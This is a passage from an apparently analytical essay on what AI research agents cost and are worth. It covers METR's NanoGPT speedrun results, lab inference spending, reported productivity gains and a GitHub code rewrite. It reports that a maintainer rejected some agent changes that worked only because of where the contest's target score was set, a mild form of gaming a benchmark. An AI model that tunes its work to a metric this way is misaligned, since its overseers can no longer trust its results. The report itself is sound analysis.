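METR rounded this to $2,500, but the evidence is thin. One of the six records took five hours and gained 1.3%, while another took 16 hours and gained 0.3%, so the cost per 1% ranged from about $580 to $8,000. Opus 4.6's time estimates for individual records were poor. It estimated about seven hours for one that took 40, because the contributor spent most of that time reading and experimenting before making a small change to the code.

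The figure probably leaves out a lot of work as well. One contributor reported about 500 hours of thinking and discussion over the year that weren't tied to any particular record. Spread over that person's 18 records, those hours would add about 28 to each, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. Some records also used ideas from published papers, and METR didn't count the time spent on those papers.

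METR found it somewhat reassuring that ten people produced most of the speedup, because this suggests that no large group's work went unrecorded. But it also means a typical entrant would need to spend far more than $2,500 to gain 1%, and a lab can't assume its next hire will perform like one of the ten.

The cost per 1% stayed roughly level as training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, which supports the estimate. METR could therefore treat human progress as linear over the short range that agents covered.

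### What the agents achieved

METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to cover both tokens and chips. They started from a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds of training time and could use 32 H100s at once for up to five days. The two human contributors had worked mostly on one chip at a time and had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most of the models' runs, and METR thought its setup encouraged agents to run too many. It expected a better setup to make the agents' gains cheaper, but not much larger.

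GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR tested their programs again. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries enough variations will find one that looks faster by luck. If the random variation were typically 0.3%, the luckiest of 650 useless changes would seem to save about 0.9%. To remove this effect, METR ran each promising program at least 40 more times.

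The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, gains comparable to one or two typical human records.

The contest's maintainer then judged which changes were good enough to add to the shared code. About 70% of the ideas qualified, but they accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. That left usable gains of about 0.9% for Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for GPT-5.5. At $2,500 for each 1%, a person could have produced those gains for $2,250 and $1,250, so counting only usable changes would put each model's horizon at or below that amount.

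The maintainer's favourite change came from GPT-5.5, which timed the steps of the training run, found that preparing the data was slowing the chips down, and rewrote that part of the program to save about 0.4%. Opus 4.8 gave the last stage of training a larger share of the run, so training reached the target about 60 steps sooner. The maintainer accepted both changes but rejected several others that worked only because of where the target score was set. One of these stopped updating part of the network when the score was almost at the target, which saved time in the contest but would be too fragile to use elsewhere.

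Even many of the acceptable changes were "mostly fiddling with knobs", in the maintainer's words, and less useful for training other models. A saving is worth little to a lab unless it carries over to the lab's own large runs. Some human contributions did carry over. Cunningham and Shetty give the example of Muon, a training method that a contributor developed in 2024. It cut the contest time by 21%, and companies later adopted it for much larger models such as Kimi K2. METR's price for human work counts only the speedup in the contest, so it leaves out the value of any wider use.

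The choice of starting point also affects the horizons. The March 2026 record already included a few improvements made with the help of AI, so some of the easy ones were gone. When METR tried an older starting point, improvement was too easy, because the models had memorized later records from their training data and applied them.

### At a frontier lab's wages

The horizons are very sensitive to the assumed cost of human work. METR recalculated them for three costs:

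| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon for Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The middle row assumes $150 an hour, which is a junior researcher's salary. An average Anthropic employee costs $645 an hour, or $10,320 for 16 hours, so the bottom row is the relevant one for a frontier lab. If the lab's researchers work faster than the contest's best volunteers, the right figure is somewhere between the middle and bottom rows.

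But $14,400 is the expenditure horizon, and the lab should stop long before it gets there. The table of horizons shows roughly how much earlier. At each horizon, the agent has gained exactly what a person would have gained for the same money, so dividing the horizon by the human cost gives the agent's speedup at that point. For Opus 4.8:

| Total spent on the agent | Speedup so far | Cost of each further 1% since the row above | Saving, if a person costs $10,000 per 1% |
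|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | 0.12% | $1,000 | $1,080 |
| $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,650 | $9,900 |
| $14,400 | 1.44% | $92,500 | $0 |

A lab that paid $10,000 per 1% for human work would save about $9,900 by stopping at $3,300, and nothing by continuing to $14,400. The $14,400 in the last row is more than METR spent on any run, so that row is presumably based on the assumption that the agent would have found nothing further. The best stopping point could be somewhat above or below $3,300. If human work costs $2,500 per 1%, which is METR's own figure, the lab should stop earlier, because the agent's average cost per 1% between $120 and $3,300 was slightly higher than a person's.

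A lab can release the money in stages. METR found that for newer models, each doubling of spending bought roughly the same extra speedup, up to a few thousand dollars. Suppose each doubling buys a 0.3% speedup. A human researcher who costs $10,320 per 1% would provide the same gain for about $3,100. Raising AI spending from $1,000 to $2,000 costs an extra $1,000, and raising it from $2,000 to $4,000 costs an extra $2,000, so both are worth paying for. Going from $4,000 to $8,000 costs an extra $4,000, so the lab should spend that money on the researcher instead. The lab should test each gain again before releasing the next stage, because the first result may have been due to chance.

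### Newer models and longer runs

The Decoder points out that METR's study didn't include Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are newer still. Later runs suggest that newer models can make considerably more progress.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs of 18 models in August 2026 on another track of the same contest, one that counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents had no internet access and started from a program that needed 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600.

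| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

Fable 5 saved 280 steps in the first 24 hours, then took another 7.7 days to save 284 more. At $2 per chip-hour, its eight chips cost $384 a day, so each step saved cost about $1.40 on the first day and $10.40 afterwards, not counting tokens.

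Some of the later gains came from better research habits. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. One late retest saved 31 steps. The weaker models often dropped an idea after a single bad result, or after their own coding mistake made it fail. A lab that stopped paying after the first unproductive day would miss gains like Fable 5's, so it should judge a strong agent over several days.

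These results don't give an expenditure horizon, because nobody has estimated what people's work on this track cost. The agents also started from a point far behind the human record, where more easy improvements were left, and none of them found a fundamentally new method. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs and continued only the most promising, so the best run's cost leaves out what the others cost. Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after a day. METR's horizons, which come from one long run per model, may be just as variable.

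Progress costs much more when agents start close to the human record. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 spent two weeks in May on the same track. They used about 14,000 chip-hours on some 10,000 experiments and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a gain of 2%. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $28,000, or $14,000 for each 1%. But Prime Intellect was using idle chips. If electricity was the only extra cost, at 18 to 27 cents per chip-hour, the total was $2,500 to $3,800, or less than $2,000 for each 1%. A lab should therefore let an agent continue for much longer when its chips would otherwise be idle.

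Another test, NanoGPT-Bench from the company Intology, gave agents 2.7 days on eight chips. According to Prime Intellect, the agents recovered less than a tenth of the progress people had made in five months.

METR has continued to evaluate new models on a restricted version of the contest called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, including Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, mainly because of its strong results on this version. That suggests a longer expenditure horizon, but calculating it would also require the cost of human work on the restricted version.

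The agents in all these tests work alone, but most researchers work with an agent. In a pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a training script with its help. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. At $645 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth about $2,300. So an agent may be worth keeping as a researcher's assistant even after it has stopped finding improvements by itself.

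### Why small spending can go with large value

Because agents' returns diminish quickly, a lab may get a lot of value from them while spending little. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) shows why with a short derivation. Let E be the lab's spending on agents and V = f(E) the value of the work they produce. The lab wants to maximize V − E.

1. It should keep spending until the next dollar returns exactly one dollar of value, so at the best level f′(E) = 1.
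2. The elasticity of returns is the percentage by which value rises when spending rises by 1%. It equals f′(E) × E ÷ V.
3. Since f′(E) is 1 at the best level, the elasticity there is simply E ÷ V.

If this quantity is 0.1, the lab should spend a tenth of what the agents' work is worth. It is different from the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments.

In the apple-picking example, a person would charge about $1,100 for the next improvement at the stopping point. The agent's 9.1 improvements cost $2,400 and are worth $10,000 at that price, so the elasticity is 0.24. Spending 1% more, or $24, would add 0.24% of $10,000 in value, which is also $24.

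Now suppose each improvement is worth $11,000 and the lab can't find anyone else to look for them. The best amount to spend on the agent rises only to about $4,700, though the value of its work rises to $109,000. Spending only doubles when each improvement is worth ten times as much, because by that point the agent has found almost every improvement it can.

By the same reasoning, shares of spending are a misleading guide to shares of value. Suppose a lab spends $1 million on agents, with an elasticity of 0.1, and $9 million on people, with an elasticity of 0.6. If the lab has set both amounts optimally, the agents' work is worth $10 million and the people's $15 million, so agents account for 10% of the spending but 40% of the value.

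Cunningham's calculation treats the two kinds of value as separate. In the apple-picking model they overlap, because people would eventually have found the low apples themselves, so the agents contribute less than the calculation suggests. The result also holds only for a lab that is already spending the right amount. If managers push everyone to use agents as much as possible, spending could easily exceed the value it produces.

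Cunningham believes that agents can do most tasks either more cheaply than people or not at all. If so, paying much more to run the same agent for longer will rarely be worthwhile, and a lab should save its money for a more capable model. Fable 5's slow gains over eight days suggest that agents sometimes reach their limits more gradually.

Low spending doesn't prove high value either, since a lab would also spend little on a useless agent. To tell the difference, the lab could raise one team's agent budget by 10% and measure how much the value of the agents' work rises. If it rises by 1%, the elasticity is about 0.1. If the team was already spending the right amount, its agents are worth about ten times what they cost.

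## Checking the estimate against what labs spend

Outsiders can look at what researchers already spend on agents, though they can't raise a team's agent budget and measure the result. OpenAI's unusually detailed published figures show that by mid-August 2026, its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The research organisation's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI says the agents' total running time was below the staff's total working time until June.

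Most of this spending was new. According to an OpenAI chart described by Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily use stayed near zero through February, then reached about $150 in June and about $600 in August. For October, The Rundown AI gives a median of $2,400 a day and an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. Udinmwen puts the heaviest spending in OpenAI's November report at up to $23,000 a day.

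### A year at these rates

Annualising the August figure for heavy users gives:

$7,000 × 250 working days = $1.75 million

$7,000 × 365 days = about $2.6 million

The first total is right if the $7,000 is an average over working days and the agents don't run at weekends, and the second if it is an average over the whole week. OpenAI doesn't specify which.

| Researcher | Inference per day | Over 250 days | Over 365 days |
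|---|---|---|---|
| Median, August | $600 | $150,000 | $219,000 |
| Median, October | $2,400 | $600,000 | $876,000 |
| 90th percentile, August | $7,000 | $1.75 million | $2.6 million |
| Heaviest reported, November | $23,000 | $5.75 million | $8.4 million |

Anthropic's average employee costs $1.29 million a year, and a researcher there might cost $2.06 million. A heavy user's agents cost more than the average employee whether or not weekends are counted, but they cost more than the researcher only if weekends are included. OpenAI's pay may differ, and the company uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

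Nobody had spent at these rates for a full year. Willison's description of the chart implies that the median researcher used about $25,000 of inference between February and August. The people at the 90th percentile may also change from month to month as projects start and end.

Still, these figures make an expensive AI researcher seem less unusual. A system that cost $1,000 an hour would cost $8,000 for an eight-hour day, not much more than a heavy user was already spending in August. Running it around the clock would cost $24,000 a day, about the same as the heaviest spending in the November report.

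### An hourly rate, and two other traps

Dividing the median researcher's $600 by 3.1 workdays, or 24.8 hours, doesn't give a sound hourly cost for an agent. The result, $24, mixes a median with an average that includes the heaviest users.

Suppose agents cost $50 an hour and ten researchers use 0, 2, 4, 8, 12, 12, 15, 20, 35 and 140 agent-hours a day. The median researcher uses 12 agent-hours and spends $600, the heaviest user spends $7,000, and the average use is 24.8 agent-hours. The two spending figures and the average match OpenAI's, but dividing the median spend by the average hours gives about $24 an hour, even though every agent cost $50.

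The published figures do set a minimum. At least a tenth of the researchers spent $7,000 or more, and the next 40% spent at least $600. Even if everyone else spent nothing:

average spending = 10% × $7,000 + 40% × $600 = $940 a day

$940 ÷ 24.8 hours = about $38 an hour

The $38 an hour is nearly four times the $10 estimated earlier for one busy instance. Part of the gap may come from older prices, since the same pattern of tokens would have cost about $18 an hour at GPT-6 Astra's rates. Willison guesses that spending jumped in late July because staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Faster modes and very long sessions could explain some of the rest. The $38 figure also depends on the spending and the running time covering the same people, days and tools, and OpenAI warns that its measures miss some use. Even so, $10 an hour may be too little for a lab to budget for its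 own staff's agents.

Another mistake is to treat the API price as OpenAI's cost. If 60% of Anthropic's computing serves customers, as assumed earlier, each dollar of that computing brings in about $2.87. At the same ratio, $7,000 of inference a day would use about $2,440 of OpenAI's computing, or $610,000 over 250 working days. If customers were waiting for the chips, though, the daily cost could be $7,000 or more. None of these figures includes the experiments the agents ran.

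The third mistake is to treat running time as output. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, writes that the agents produce more than three days of research output for each day the human researchers work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly describes the 3.1 figure as the agents' total running time. An agent that works all day on a task and fails still adds a full workday to the count. If a new model does the same work in half the time, the count falls even though the research hasn't changed. Running time can also understate output, since an agent that succeeds may do several days of human work in one day.

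### What the spending proves

Spending on this scale shows that OpenAI's managers expect a return, or are at least willing to wait for one, since they can see the totals and could impose a limit. It is much weaker evidence that each dollar spent returns at least a dollar, because the people who decide how much to use may not pay for what they use.

OpenAI doesn't cap its employees' AI use, according to SmarterX, which publishes commentary on AI. OpenAI describes "low-friction access" to agents. In a note on the $165,000 Bun rewrite, Willison calls free tokens a perk of working at Anthropic. A researcher who pays nothing has reason to start another agent whenever it might help at all. If the agent costs $100 to run and has a 1% chance of saving an hour's work, the researcher gains a little and the lab loses more than $90 on average.

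People also run agents to learn what the agents can do, or because their colleagues run them. Some of that is worthwhile for a company that sells agents, since its staff find faults before customers do. But that benefits the product, and a lab shouldn't count it as research. Kahn notes a more than tenfold gap between median and heavy users, and suggests that a few people are comfortable running many agents while most are hesitant. If so, neither group has necessarily found the right amount.

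OpenAI's November report has one piece of evidence about value as well as use. Among 101 people surveyed, the median respondent was willing, at least in theory, to give up 40% of the team in return for three months with frontier agents, according to The Rundown AI. If that means doing without those colleagues for the same three months, the offer has a price. For each member of the original team, it comes to:

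40% × $2.06 million × ¼ year = about $206,000

At October's median rate, three months of agents cost about $150,000 per researcher at API prices, so the agents would be worth the money. Using the average employee's $1.29 million instead lowers the offer to $129,000, and the agents would not quite be worth it. The respondents also didn't actually give anyone up. A better test would let teams exchange their agent budget for experiment chips, which researchers badly want, and measure how much of the budget they kept.

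Cunningham's result on spending and value warns against reading the totals the other way too: a small bill can accompany very valuable work.

### The gains that labs report

If a researcher's work is worth the $2.06 million a year the researcher costs, agents at August's median spending need to raise the researcher's output by only 7% to cover their cost. At October's median the rise needed is 29%, and at the August heavy user's spending it is 85%. These figures assume 250 days of spending a year and leave out the cost of extra experiments.

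Staff report far larger gains. METR cites a roughly fourfold gain in productivity from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, and a roughly twofold gain from a survey of its own. Taken at face value, either gain would justify even the heavy user's bill, but Anthropic and METR both urge great caution about such claims.

People are bad at answering complicated questions about quantities, which METR (2026) names as the most severe problem with its survey. The survey asked separately about speed and value because the two can be very different. For example, an agent might let a researcher make a chart in ten minutes instead of five hours. That is 30 times faster, but if the chart was never worth five hours of work, the gain in value is much smaller.

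METR (2026) was harsher about an earlier staff survey at Anthropic. In its review of the company's February risk report, it concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. In the survey on Mythos Preview, which was also small, four of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it.

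Controlled trials have the opposite bias to self-reports. In METR's trial, developers submit tasks and are randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. METR (2026) found that 30 to 50% of developers were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore misses work that AI helps with most, and METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. Self-reports are likely too high and the trial's estimate is likely too low, which leaves a wide range between them.

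Code output can be measured without asking anyone's opinion. Anthropic reports that Mythos led to an eightfold increase in the lines of code its staff merged into its shared programs. But Thomas Kwa of METR points out that researchers' other work limits how much more code they can produce by coding faster. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half deciding what to build, and each line of code needs the same amount of deciding as before. Even if coding took no time, they could produce only twice as much code. An eightfold increase means that each line now gets less human thought, so some of the additional code is probably worth less. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and conclusion of the full analysis.

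Running experiments is closer to research than writing code is. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per experimenter in August, but it is hard to credit agents for the increase, because the company's extra chips would have allowed more experiments anyway.

Anthropic has tried to measure the agents' share directly with an index of AI-led work. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad request, under human supervision. The Rundown AI notes that the index weights tasks by how long they would take people and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Even if the ratings are right, the index doesn't show how much more work got done, since Claude may have taken over tasks that people would otherwise have finished.

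The best evidence on output is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation. But it warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, or might appear larger than it was because Anthropic had understated its earlier progress. METR also said that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

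If agents really did cause most of that acceleration, they were cheap. Suppose Anthropic has about 1,300 researchers and each spends as much as OpenAI's median researcher did in October:

1,300 × $600,000 = $780 million a year

That is about 2% of Anthropic's $39.5 billion compute bill. Heavy users would push the average well above the median, but even five times that amount would be only a tenth of the bill. The "if" is the weak point, because METR had no comparable lab without agents to compare with Anthropic.

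### A project with a published bill

Individual projects are easier to judge than a whole research department. In 2026, GitHub used coding agents to rewrite the software that runs its Copilot agent, moving it from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. The tokens cost roughly $120,000 (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*). The lead engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two (Engineer's Codex, November 2026, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*).

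The comparison needs the human cost on both sides. Suppose the team would have had five engineers at $300,000 a year each. The old method would then have cost $1.5 million to $3 million. Stephen Toub, the engineer who drove the rewrite, would cost about $87,000 for 580 hours at $150 an hour. Jovanović points out that teammates also built connections to other software and reviewed the work. If four of them gave it half their time, that adds $174,000:

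$120,000 + $87,000 + $174,000 = $381,000

On these assumptions, the agents cut the cost by 75 to 87%, and people still account for two-thirds of what remains.

The saving is real only if GitHub would otherwise have paid the team. GitHub's summary of Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents. If so, GitHub would have kept the old program, and the rewrite is worth whatever the faster software is worth. In GitHub's benchmarks, the new version ran three to six times as fast in its standard form. But such gains can matter less than they sound. Willison relays that Claude Code started 10% faster after the Bun rewrite and that barely anyone noticed.

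A researcher spending $2,400 a day on inference would match GitHub's $120,000 bill in 50 working days, and one spending $7,000 a day would match it in about 17. GitHub's money paid for 800,000 lines of working software, so a lab could reasonably ask what each researcher had produced for the same amount.

Labs might have less to show and still be using the money well, because a rewrite is an easier job than research. The old program defines the right answer, so an engineer can give both versions the same input, compare the results and have the agent fix any difference. Bun's developers had a test suite with a million assertions, or checks on what the program should do. GitHub could also replace its software piece by piece, and did so without anyone reading all of the new code. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests, or batches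 of changes submitted for review, while the company kept releasing new versions.

A researcher looking for a better training method has no old program to copy. An agent can write the code for a new method as easily as it translates an old one, but only an experiment can show whether the method works, and most don't. If each test run costs $12,000, as in the earlier example, testing ten ideas that fail costs as much as all the tokens GitHub used for the rewrite. The rewrite is therefore good evidence of what agents cost on checkable engineering inside a lab, such as moving training code to a new kind of chip, but poor evidence of what they cost on other research.

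### What Anthropic tells investors

A company's plans are another sign of what it expects from AI research. Mowshowitz concludes from a detailed reading of Anthropic's prospectus that its core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves AI. He puts the company's funds on hand in October at about $131 billion. Five AI researchers running around the clock at $1,000 an hour would cost $43.8 million a year, or about 0.03% of that.

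A prospectus is good evidence of what a company plans to do, since the company can be sued for misleading investors. It is weaker evidence that the plan will be profitable, because a company selling shares has an incentive to be optimistic about growth.

Anthropic has also publicly urged caution about AI's ability to build its successors. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and wrote that this ability "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because they are so uncertain about alignment. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the company would expect its figures to change if labs coordinated on a slower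 pace. According to Mowshowitz, though, Anthropic won't slow down alone.

These commitments affect both the pace of research and the break-even price of an AI researcher, because oversight takes staff time. A lab that takes its own warnings seriously has to include that time in the estimate, even when the AI could do the work without oversight.
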